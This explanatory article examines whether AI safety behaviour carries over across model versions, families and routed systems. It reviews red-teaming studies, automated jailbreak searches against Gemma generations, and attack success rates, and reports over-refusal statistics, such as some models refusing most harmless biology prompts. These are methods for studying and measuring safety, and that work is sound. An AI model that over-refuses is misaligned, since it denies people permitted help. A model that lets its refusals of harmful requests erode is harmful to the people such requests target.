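# Whether an AI Model's Safety Behaviour Carries Over to New Versions, Other Models and Systems of Several Models

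## What it means for a safety behaviour to carry over

The safety behaviour of an AI model is what it does where harm is possible, such as refusing a request, answering honestly, or keeping to rules and permissions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn these behaviours in training. Developers and outside researchers measure them by sending a model a fixed set of requests and sorting the replies. The results describe only one version of one model, reached through one interface, at the time of the test. But people also use them as a guide to the next release, a cheaper model from the same developer, or a product that includes the model. A safety behaviour carries over if it is still present in untested cases like these.

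Suppose a company runs a study assistant for biology students on GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Before launch, the company tests the model with some dangerous requests and some harmless ones, and is satisfied with which ones it refuses. It also sets its software to use only the exact version it tested, gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI will shut that version down on 11 December 2026 and recommends gpt-6.1-sol as the replacement. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch. This comparison would be unnecessary if test results from the old model automatically applied to the new one.

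Suppose the company uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 instead. Automated checks screen every request, and as Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, many flagged biology questions can go to a less capable model, currently Claude Opus 5. The company has to turn on this rerouting, because it is off by default for software that calls the model directly. If it does, its students get answers from two models, and a test of Fable's own replies covers only one.

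The company may be relying on any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. To show that a result holds for the *next version*, somebody has to send both versions the same requests under the same conditions. Showing that it holds for *another model* takes more evidence, because size, data and training recipe may all differ at once, which makes agreement on one test a weaker guide to agreement on another. The other model might be a smaller member of the same model family (the models one developer releases under one name, across generations and sizes) or a product of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The claim about a *system that contains the model* also covers everything the provider has placed around the model, including filters, search tools and other models.

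Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that evaluation should focus on the system in the first place, because what matters to a user is the policy that decides when to look something up, when to call a larger model and when not to answer. A component that picks models can do well on average and still send the high-stakes requests to a cheaper model. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but a small finding in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) supports their argument. That study asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about the "genetic integrity" of human groups. One model version refused in all fifteen runs on one interface, but returned a score of 25 every time through the API, the channel by which software calls a model. The refusal then weakened in the next release. Because the finding comes from one prompt, it shows that such gaps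 occur but not how common they are.

### How the model behind a name can change

Four terms cover most of the ways in which users end up with something other than the model that somebody tested.

- A **snapshot** is one fixed, dated version of a model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.
- An **alias** is a model name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot; by OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated what stands behind the name chat-latest on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026.
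- A **router** is a component that decides which model in a pool answers each request.
- A **fallback** hands a request to another model after a check flags it.

A model's name is a poor guide to which of these is at work. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes family identifiers such as "GPT-5", which refer to a product line, from snapshot identifiers, which refer to one unchanging version of a model. The two can look almost the same. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that resolves to the most recent dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot and will never point to a different one.

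A snapshot fixes only the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Anthropic notes that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the weights can change while the model's name stays the same, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. The difference can be larger with a fallback, because the provider changes both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* states that the company sets safeguards for each model individually. After a fallback, the response names the model that answered.

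### Why nothing guarantees that refusals persist

In pre-training, a model gains knowledge and fluency by learning to predict text from an enormous corpus. In post-training, the developer tunes the model on example conversations and on judgements about which answers are better. Refusals come mostly from post-training, which developers redo for each release. In *expanding on sycophancy*, a 2025 post about a GPT-4o update it had withdrawn, OpenAI counted five major updates to that model since its launch the previous May and added that "Each update involves new post-training". A refusal survives an update either because the new training happened to preserve it or because somebody worked to keep it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) write in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that whether a model family keeps its refusal habits in future generations depends on the developer's post-training objectives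 staying stable.

Further training can weaken a model's habit of refusing harmful requests, even when that training has nothing to do with safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tuned a small open model, OLMo-2 with one billion parameters, on 100,000 example instructions, some of which taught it to refuse. They then trained it on pairs of answers to favour the more helpful one, and its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 32 percentage points, averaged over three test sets. In a separate run, they rewarded the tuned model for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and refusals fell by 17 points.

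Lu and colleagues also found that two models with nearly the same test scores can react differently to the same further training, which should worry a tester more. A second copy of the model had read 500 million tokens (word fragments) of safety-related text at the very end of pre-training, where the first had read ordinary web text. After instruction tuning, the two copies scored within about a point of each other on all the tests used to match them, which covered refusal, general ability and following instructions. Under the same further training, the copy with the safety text lost 24 points where the other lost 32, and 6 where the other lost 17. A good refusal score is therefore limited evidence of how well a model will refuse after an update. However, these models are tiny by current standards, the protection shrank to about half a point when the safety text made up only a hundredth of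 a percent of pre-training, and the protected copy also refused more harmless prompts.

### Measuring refusals in both directions

That last detail is the reason a single refusal rate will not do. A model can fail by refusing what it should answer or by answering what it should refuse, and each failure has its own measure:

- The **over-refusal rate** is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.
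- The **harmful compliance rate** is the share of harmful requests that it answers with harmful content.

Al Hasan and Biswas write these rates as conditional probabilities, P(refusal | harmless request) and P(unsafe output | harmful request), after sorting every reply into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Some replies to a harmful request count as safe compliance because they help only with its innocent part, as in the "safe completions" that OpenAI trains for. The harmful compliance rate can therefore be lower than the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse.

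Across the 21 open-weight models in the same study, the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of complying with harmful ones were practically uncorrelated (r = −0.032). On a benchmark of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and complied with 30%. Those two models alone would suggest a trade-off, but Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both rates, and Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. The harmful compliance figures are less certain than the over-refusal figures because the two AI judges in the study largely agreed on what counted as over-refusal but differed substantially on what counted as harmful.

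**Refusal calibration** is how well a model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, judged by both rates together. A common summary is Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing:

J = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one scores 1. A model that refuses everything, refuses nothing or refuses at random scores 0. A negative score means the model refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

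Biology gives the clearest example of how much calibration can vary between models with the same safety score. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target. One task, for example, is to design a molecule that binds to a human growth-factor receptor (benign), a tuberculosis protein (borderline) or a bacterial toxin under strict US controls (dual-use). They sent all 141 prompts to 19 models in May 2026, five times each, and had three AI judges classify the replies. Another fifteen prompts request plainly harmful output with no medical or defensive purpose, and the benchmark's standard is that a well-aligned model should refuse these at least 95% of the time.

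On the live results page, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, nine models meet that standard. Their refusal of benign prompts runs from 3% to 91%.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J, using the fifteen dangerous prompts | J, using the dual-use prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 0.92 | 0.13 |
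| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

These nine models behave almost the same on the dangerous prompts, but Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 respond very differently to a biology student's questions. A buyer who looked only at the dangerous prompts would miss that difference.

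The last two columns differ sharply for Gemini 3.1 Pro because J depends on which prompts count as "harmful". The live page uses the dangerous prompts and calls the result the paper's headline metric, whereas Weidener and colleagues base their analyses on the dual-use prompts. Dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose, so a model may well be right to answer one, but a J based on them counts that answer as a failure. The dangerous prompts are closer to what most people mean by harmful, but there are only fifteen such prompts.

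The table also probably doesn't compare the models alone. Of 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models in the main test, 2,218 carried the same reason code, and on the fifteen dangerous prompts every Anthropic refusal came back as a filtered response. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the pattern to Anthropic's whole access path, including its filters, rather than to the weights alone. A company that used the same model with different filters could not count on getting the same numbers.

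### When two versions refuse equally often

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a provider replaces version 1 of a model with version 2. Assume for simplicity that each version gives a harmful answer to any harmful request it does not refuse.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 100) | 95 | 90 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 900) | 45 | 50 |
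| Total refusals (of 1,000) | 140 | 140 |
| Harmful compliance rate | 5% | 10% |
| Over-refusal rate | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Youden's J | 0.90 | 0.84 |

A dashboard that tracked only the overall refusal rate would show no change, even though harmful compliance has doubled. J does fall, from 0.90 to 0.84, but that sounds milder than a doubling. Because J adds the two error rates together with equal weight, readers also need the separate rates to see which kind of error grew.

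Even the two rates leave open how many requests got different treatment. For this, Abbas and colleagues propose a drift statistic, D, the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = P(g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x))

Here x is a request drawn from the kind of traffic the system receives, and g₁ and g₂ are what versions 1 and 2 do with it, such as answer it, refuse it or pass it to a person. In the example, D can be anywhere from 1% to 11%. At the low end, version 2 answers five harmful requests that version 1 refused and refuses five harmless ones that version 1 did not, so the outcome changes for only these ten requests out of 1,000.

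At the high end, the two versions make entirely different mistakes. The 5 harmful requests that version 1 answers and the 10 that version 2 answers do not overlap, which makes 15 changes. Nor do the 45 harmless requests that version 1 refuses and the 50 that version 2 refuses, which adds 95. The total is 110 changes, and every figure in the table is the same as before.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) uses *churn* to mean the total amount of changed behaviour, as opposed to the net change in score. The paper tracks revisions of a prompt, but churn is calculated the same way for revisions of a model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses *negative flip* to mean a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which can happen even when the new version scores higher overall. The example contains between 10 and 60 negative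 flips, offset in the score by up to 50 improvements. For the company with the study assistant, the negative flips are requests that worked when it tested them and no longer do.

Abbas and colleagues name two limits of D. An update may change outcomes for the better, so a value above zero is not in itself a failure. D also misses any change in what an answer contains as long as both versions answer, so a model whose replies to harmful requests became more detailed would show no drift. Language models also usually pick their words with some randomness, and *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* includes a model version that refused on some runs and gave a score on others even at the setting meant to remove that randomness. A tester who finds that two versions disagree on 3% of requests therefore needs to know how often the old version's outcomes differ when the same requests are repeated.

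In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues compared three successive versions of Claude Opus on 703 matched trials, which provides a real pair of updates to compare with the invented pair. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, 6 trials changed between refusal and non-refusal, 3 in each direction, so D is 0.9% and J is unchanged. The trials involved random sampling, so D includes chance disagreement as well as any effect of the update. Because D is so small, chance cannot have contributed much.

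Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the outcome changed in 113 trials (a D of 16%), and 112 of those went from an answer to a refusal. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the added strictness could not improve that score. Almost all the new refusals were on benign prompts, where the refusal rate rose from 33% to 77%, and J dropped from 0.667 to 0.234. The update from 4.5 to 4.6 had changed little, which gave good reason to expect the same of this one. Opus 4.8, tested later with two of the three judges replaced, refused 57% of the benign prompts.

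## Eight commercial models tested with the same 726 prompts

Weidener and colleagues could compare three versions of Claude Opus because they had sent each one the same prompts. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou made the same kind of comparison between versions of the two models behind ChatGPT. They put 100 sensitive questions, which the models should not answer directly, to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and labelled the replies by hand. Between the two versions, GPT-4's share of direct answers fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%.

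GPT-4 had also become less likely to answer questions where little harm was possible. Its response rate on 1,506 opinion-poll questions fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them, but 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice to check how much its answers varied by chance. Only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs, so most of the 27% came from the update.

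These tests counted direct answers but did not measure how harmful the answers were. A larger study used human raters to judge harm in four model families, from one generation to the next.

### Four models and their successors

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, tested four models that accept both text and images: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. Twenty-six red teamers (people who try to provoke harmful output) wrote 363 scenarios about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Each scenario has a text-only version and one with an image, for a total of 726 prompts. The same team, at the data company Appen, later sent the same prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni, and published a comparison of the two phases in February 2026.

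Raters who did not know which model had replied scored each reply from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), and gave 82,256 ratings in all. The study's attack success rate is the share of ratings above 1, so even a rating of 2 ("mildly harmful"), which the scale describes as minor and negligible, counts as a successful attack.

| Older and newer model | All prompts | With images | Text alone |
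|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 0.19 → 0.27 | 0.09 → 0.27 | 0.30 → 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.19 | 0.12 → 0.20 |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 0.62 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.50 | 0.63 → 0.60 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 0.39 → 0.34 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.31 → 0.33 |

On these figures, the two safest families got worse and the other two improved. In every column, Claude had the lowest rate, followed by GPT, Qwen and Pixtral. A buyer would therefore have chosen the same family from the older results as from the newer ones, but would have been wrong by a factor of two if they had used Claude Sonnet 3.5's rate to predict Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

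GPT's overall rate also combines two opposite changes. Its rate tripled with images and fell slightly with text alone, so a company that tested only text would have reported an improvement.

Two of the four pairs partly compare different models rather than successive versions of the same model. Pixtral Large is bigger than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni belongs to a different product line from Qwen VL Plus.

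### How fewer flat refusals can raise measured harm

A flat refusal always scores 1, so a model can keep its attack success rate low just by refusing. Raters marked such replies as "default refusals" if the model had declined to engage at all. They did so in 62.8% of GPT-4o's ratings and 0.4% of GPT-5's. The effect is easier to see if the rate is split into two factors:

attack success rate = share of ratings where the model engaged × share of those ratings above 1

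For GPT-4o this gives 0.37 × 0.52 = 0.19, and for GPT-5 it gives 0.996 × 0.27 = 0.27. GPT-5 engaged with almost every prompt, but raters saw harm in its engaged replies about half as often as in GPT-4o's. These harm rates are not strictly comparable, because GPT-4o engaged with only some of the prompts, and those may have been an unusual mix. Still, a model can become more careful in what it writes and score worse overall by engaging with more prompts. Van Doren and Ford had recommended in 2025 that evaluations report both harm among engaged replies and how often a model engages.

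The same calculation gives a different result for Claude, where the loss of flat refusals explains little of the increase. Claude's share of engaged ratings rose from 87% to 99%, and the harmful share of those ratings rose from 12% to 19%.

GPT-5 may have declined more requests than its figure of 0.4% suggests, because a rater who reads a refusal followed by useful safe material could reasonably decide that the model had engaged. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies how models word their refusals. GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals and carried out an alternative task in 7%. For GPT-5, the figures were 40% and 66%, though 98% of its refusals were still explicit.

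OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such safe completions. As *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains, the training penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards help, including indirect help. One would expect a model trained like this to make more small slips and fewer serious ones, and the ratings fit that expectation:

| Share of ratings | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
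|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly harmful (2) | 4.0% | 13.9% | 4.9% | 11.0% |
| Moderately harmful or worse (3–5) | 15.2% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Extremely harmful (5) | 5.2% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

GPT's increase is entirely in the mildest category. If the team had counted only ratings of 3 or more, it would still have reported that Claude got worse, but it would have reported that GPT improved.

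Flat refusals probably also explain why GPT's results for images and text diverged. The team estimated that GPT-4o had an 83% chance of flatly refusing a prompt with images and a 40% chance of flatly refusing one with text alone. Its very low attack success rate with images, 0.09, may therefore have come less from assessing the images well than from often refusing them outright. GPT-5 no longer does this, and its rates for the two kinds of prompt are almost equal.

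Scoring refusals as "not at all harmful" also means that a rater gives the same 1 to a bare refusal and to a safe, useful answer. The benchmark has no harmless requests as a control, so nobody can use it to calculate an over-refusal rate or refusal calibration. The results therefore can't show whether GPT-5 has become more useful than GPT-4o on innocent questions that sound dangerous.

### Three raters and a reversed result

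Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones. The statistical analysis of refusals counts 29 participants, so the two panels apparently did not overlap. If the second panel was stricter, the newer models would look less safe even if they were not. The harm ratings also give a less precise comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5, with a standard error of 0.24, than between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which the same people rated, with a standard error of 0.07.

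A follow-up by the same team makes it possible to check how much the panel mattered. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, compared English and Mexican Spanish versions of the 726 prompts on the same four newer models. They had nine Spanish-speaking raters, so they kept nine of their twelve English-speaking ones, chosen to match on age and gender. The attack success rates in English changed considerably:

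| Newer model | Older model's rate | Newer model, twelve raters | Newer model, nine raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 26.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 19.1% | 11.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 62.4% | 54.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen Omni | 38.6% | 33.9% | 31.2% |

With nine raters, the regressions in GPT and Claude almost disappear. If both papers used the same ratings, subtraction implies that the other three raters called about 52% of GPT-5's replies harmful to some degree, compared with 18% for the nine. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures are about 43% and 11%.

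The three may have been right. The team chose the nine for their demographics, not their accuracy, and partial answers are hard to judge. Raters gave identical scores 79% of the time for GPT-4o but 62% for GPT-5. Almost everyone agrees that a bare refusal is harmless, but people differ on whether a cautious answer to a bad question is slightly harmful. When a model moves from refusals to cautious answers, its safety score therefore depends more on who rates it.

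According to the February comparison, GPT and Claude had become more vulnerable. Ford and colleagues concluded in May that the attack success rate had fallen in three of the four families and was essentially unchanged for Claude. They report that GPT's rate fell from 19.2% to 14.7%, but the second figure averages GPT-5's English and Spanish results, while GPT-4o was tested only in English. In English alone, the rate fell from 19.2% to 18.1%, a change too small to mean much when the panels differ.

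### Errors inside the February comparison

Data in the study's appendix help correct several of its statements, including the claim that Claude looked safest because it refused so often. Raters recorded flat refusals in 13% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 63% for GPT-4o and 40% for Qwen Omni. The statistical estimates of refusal are consistent with these ratings, and are below 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both kinds of prompt. Claude's low scores must have come mostly from harmless replies that engaged with the request.

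The main text also gives attack success rates for the older models that disagree with the appendix (6.7% for GPT-4o, 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 71.5% for Pixtral 12B). These numbers match estimates that Van Doren and Ford published in 2025. The estimates come from a statistical model and describe a typical prompt and rater, whereas an attack success rate is a simple share of all ratings. The two can differ widely when some prompts succeed much more often than others. Comparing the 6.7% with GPT-5's 27% would suggest a fourfold increase, but the observed shares differ by a factor of 1.4.

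The appendix is inconsistent about Claude Sonnet 3.5's attack success rate. It lists the rate as 0.09 (9%), but the ratings printed a few pages later give 10.7%, which is also the figure in the May paper. With the 10.7% figure, Claude's apparent increase is somewhat less than a doubling, even when all twelve raters are included.

The team also warns that its statistical model of harm did not fully converge, meaning the fitting procedure stopped before settling on the best estimates. This makes the significance tests and estimated effects less reliable, but the plain shares of ratings do not depend on the statistical model.

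### What holds with either panel

The order of the four families in English is the same with nine raters as with twelve. The declines in Pixtral and Qwen and GPT's split between images and text also remain. With nine raters, GPT's rate rises from 8.4% to 18.6% with images and falls from 30.1% to 17.7% with text alone. The choice of panel affects the size of each change but not its direction. Strictness alone can't easily explain this split, since a stricter panel should push both rates up.

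The evidence does not support the claim that GPT and Claude became more vulnerable overall. There is also no good evidence that they became safer overall, because nobody knows how the first seventeen raters would have scored the newer models. GPT's drop in the most serious ratings is more convincing, because it appears even with the three strict raters included.

The ranking of the model families changed somewhat in Spanish. Qwen Omni's responses were marked harmful in 35.6% of ratings and Pixtral Large's in 32.0%, which reverses their order, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were tied at about 11%. Different people rated the two languages, so differences between the panels may again explain some of the change. But a panel that was only more lenient would have lowered every model's rate, and Qwen Omni's rose.

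The study is also less precise than its 82,256 ratings make it look, because they cover only 5,808 replies, one for each prompt and model. Unlike Chen and colleagues, the team did not repeat prompts, so it cannot separate the effect of a new model from chance differences between runs. Ford and colleagues found that the prompt explained more of the variation than the model did, so a different set of 726 prompts could have produced quite different rates.

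Al Hasan and Biswas likewise warn that refusal and compliance results depend heavily on the evaluator. The Appen team saved every reply from the older models, so it could partly address this problem with little extra work by having one panel rate replies from both generations without knowing which generation each came from.

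## Successive generations of Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Yi and Mistral

One panel rated the Appen team's older models and another rated the newer ones, which left the size of each change in doubt. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this problem easier to avoid. Old generations remain available, so a tester can put all of them through the same test with the same judge. Three audits did this in 2026, and their conclusions seem to conflict:

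- *The Moving Target* (2026) compares three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Scores moved so much between generations that the paper advises against carrying them forward to a later release.
- Al Hasan and Biswas compared generations of Llama and Qwen. They concluded that refusal and compliance are stable within a family, and that a single snapshot appears "reasonably representative" of its relatives.
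- Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's Gemma and found the third more vulnerable than the second or the fourth.

The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because *The Moving Target* shares three Gemma models with Mitra and three Qwen models with Al Hasan and Biswas. The audits differ more in what they measured.

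### How much change chance alone would produce

*The Moving Target* tested twelve models on 200 items from each of five benchmarks, under three wordings of the instructions, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 decisions. The models come from four families with two updates each, and comparing scores before and after each of the eight updates on five benchmarks gives 40 changes. These changes averaged 8.0 percentage points, ignoring direction.

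A no-drift reference shows how large that average would be if nothing had really changed. It assumes that both generations have the same underlying chance of getting an item right, so that their scores differ only through luck over a limited number of answers. The expected gap is then roughly:

expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the shared probability of a correct answer and n is the number of answers from each generation. With p = 0.65 and n = 600 (200 items in three wordings), the formula gives 2.2 points. The audit's reference also averages 2.2 points, so the observed changes are 3.6 times as large as chance alone would produce.

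The true ratio may be lower, because answers to three wordings of the same question are not independent. If the wording never changed the answer, n would be only 200 and chance alone would produce a gap of 3.8 points, which is still only half the observed average.

Growth in model size explains little of the drift. The average change was 7.7 points where the number of parameters stayed the same and 8.5 points where it changed. Nearly half of the changes (47.5%) were for the worse.

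The audit is less informative about refusals. Only XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, tests them directly. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, and ToxiGen tests for hate speech. The models picked from fixed options instead of writing their own answers, and four of the five tests differ from the standard versions. All the models are small (12 billion parameters or fewer), and the audit ran them in compressed 4-bit form.

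An 8-point change on such tests is a good reason to retest, but a buyer can't tell from that change whether the new release will answer more dangerous requests. *The Moving Target* recommends retesting after any change in weights, size, chat template or training recipe.

### What stays the same in Llama and Qwen

Al Hasan and Biswas had their models write free-form answers, which makes their audit a better guide to refusals. Their main evidence for stability comes from ToxiGen's prompts about demographic groups. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the over-refusal rate rose from 6.62% to 8.61%, while the harmful compliance rate stayed below 0.12%. But Llama-3-8B, which Meta released between those two, refused 17.08% of the harmless prompts.

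The paper's appendix also gives over-refusal rates on the benchmarks XSTest, BOLD and *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). BOLD consists of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia, and OR-Bench is a large set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Harmless prompts refused | ToxiGen | OR-Bench | XSTest | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.62% | 10.38% | 9.78% | 8.87% |
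| Llama-3-8B | 17.08% | 11.12% | 4.22% | 2.80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.61% | 3.67% | 3.78% | 0.53% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 3.24% | 0.85% | 2.44% | 0.20% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.67% | 2.91% | 3.11% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.32% | 0.80% | 0.44% | 0.03% |

Between the first and last Llama models, over-refusal rose slightly on ToxiGen and fell on the other three benchmarks, by a factor of about 17 on BOLD. A tester who used only one benchmark could therefore conclude that Llama had become slightly stricter or far more lenient, depending on the benchmark.

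The difference between Qwen and Llama persists across generations. On all four benchmarks, every Qwen model in the table refuses fewer harmless prompts than every Llama model, although some of the gaps on XSTest are small enough to be due to chance. Someone who tested only the first generation of each family could have correctly predicted which family would refuse more harmless prompts in the third.

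That prediction would have been wrong for the largest models. On OR-Bench, Llama-3.3-70B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and Qwen-2.5-72B refused 0.32%. Llama-3.3-70B also gave harmful answers to 4.4% of the toxic prompts, while Qwen-2.5-72B gave none. The study used Llama-3.3-70B as its main judge, so the model graded its own answers. Even so, Llama's caution seems limited to its small models up to version 3.1.

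Al Hasan and Biswas tested their claim with an analysis of variance, which compares the spread between families with the spread within them. The result was p = 0.07 for over-refusal and p = 0.14 for harmful compliance, so neither reached the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Repeating the over-refusal test on the six ToxiGen rates in the table gives the same test statistic as the paper (F = 5.73) and a variance within Llama of about 31, compared with the 0.12 that the paper reports for Qwen. The over-refusal rate is therefore stable in Qwen but not in Llama.

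Harmful compliance on ToxiGen is so close to zero in both families that even a large relative change amounts to a small fraction of a percentage point. Llama's rate rose almost fourfold, from 0.03% to 0.11%, or from roughly 38 to 138 of the 125,672 toxic prompts.

The choice of judge matters even more. The study's second judge, a Qwen model, rated 1.12% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies as harmful compliance, ten times the first judge's figure. The correlation between the two judges' harmful compliance rates was 0.356. To see which judge was more reliable, one of the researchers read 50 XSTest replies on which the two had disagreed, and reportedly sided with the Llama judge 47 times and the Qwen judge 41 times. These numbers can't both be right, because they total 88 and the researcher could side with only one judge on each of the 50 replies. The appendix also reports that the judges agreed perfectly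 on XSTest, which contradicts the claim that they disagreed on these replies.

### Whether one rate predicts the other

Over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated across the 21 models (r = −0.032), so even a perfectly stable over-refusal rate would reveal little about harmful compliance. By contrast, Cui and colleagues reported in 2024 that, across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also refused more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

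The two studies define safety differently. Cui and colleagues measured how often a model refused toxic prompts, so answering a toxic prompt harmlessly lowered its safety score. Al Hasan and Biswas counted such an answer as safe, which weakens the link between the two rates.

Cui and colleagues also measured over-refusal on about 1,000 hard prompts, which they selected because at least three leading models refused them. The differences between generations were much larger on these prompts. Llama's refusal rate fell from 87.4% for Llama-2-7B to 69.3% for Llama-3-8B and 31.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Gemma's rose from 26.3% for the original 7B model to 80.0% for Gemma-2-9B. A family's refusal rate can therefore stay similar across generations on ordinary requests and still change a great deal on borderline ones.

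### Gemma 3's weaker results

Mitra's audit is the only one of the three that looked for each model's particular weak spots. For each generation, an automated search adapted prompts to that model and kept the ones that scored highest. The attack success rate is the share of the kept prompts whose replies an AI judge, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled as both harmful and not a refusal. Mitra also sent each model 400 standard prompts without adapting them.

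| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, adapted prompts | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| … cybercrime only | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| … misinformation only | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| … chemical and biological only | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Attack success rate, standard prompts | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

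The rates for individual categories changed much more than the overall rate. Cybercrime was the largest weakness in the first three generations and almost disappeared in the fourth. Misinformation went from a minor weakness in Gemma 2 to a severe one in Gemma 3, and was the largest in Gemma 4. Safeguards built around Gemma 2's results would therefore have focused on the wrong category by Gemma 4.

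Mitra ran the search three times per model, each time with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices. All three results for Gemma 3 (32.9% to 35.2%) were higher than every result for Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) and Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%). Three runs per model are too few for these differences to be statistically significant. The six results for any two models can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. If the models were equally vulnerable, all 20 would be equally likely, and in 2 of them one model's results would all be higher than the other's, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.10. Mitra therefore calls the pattern directional and doesn't claim significance.

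Results vary even more between seeds within single categories. In cybercrime, the three runs on Gemma 2 gave 11%, 81% and 50%, so the average of 47.2% is unreliable. The rise in the misinformation category from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, however, is far larger than the variation between runs.

The standard prompts are better evidence for the overall pattern than Mitra suggests. This fixed set of 400 prompts shows both the rise and the fall, which the paper states static benchmarks would miss entirely. Gemma 2 gave harmful replies to about 21 of the prompts and Gemma 3 to about 45. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap that large would occur only about twice in a thousand tests. This calculation accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not for mistakes by the judge.

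It is unclear why Gemma 3 did worse. It was the first Gemma generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests that the redesign may have disturbed earlier safety training. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and had the lowest rate. Another possible explanation is that more capable models are better at following the complicated prompts that such a search produces. *JailMeter* (2026) tested eleven attack methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, and reports that some smaller models looked safer because they failed to follow the instructions. In that test, attack success generally fell in newer models, especially within a family. Gemma 3 may be an exception to this trend, but one family is too few to show how common such exceptions are.

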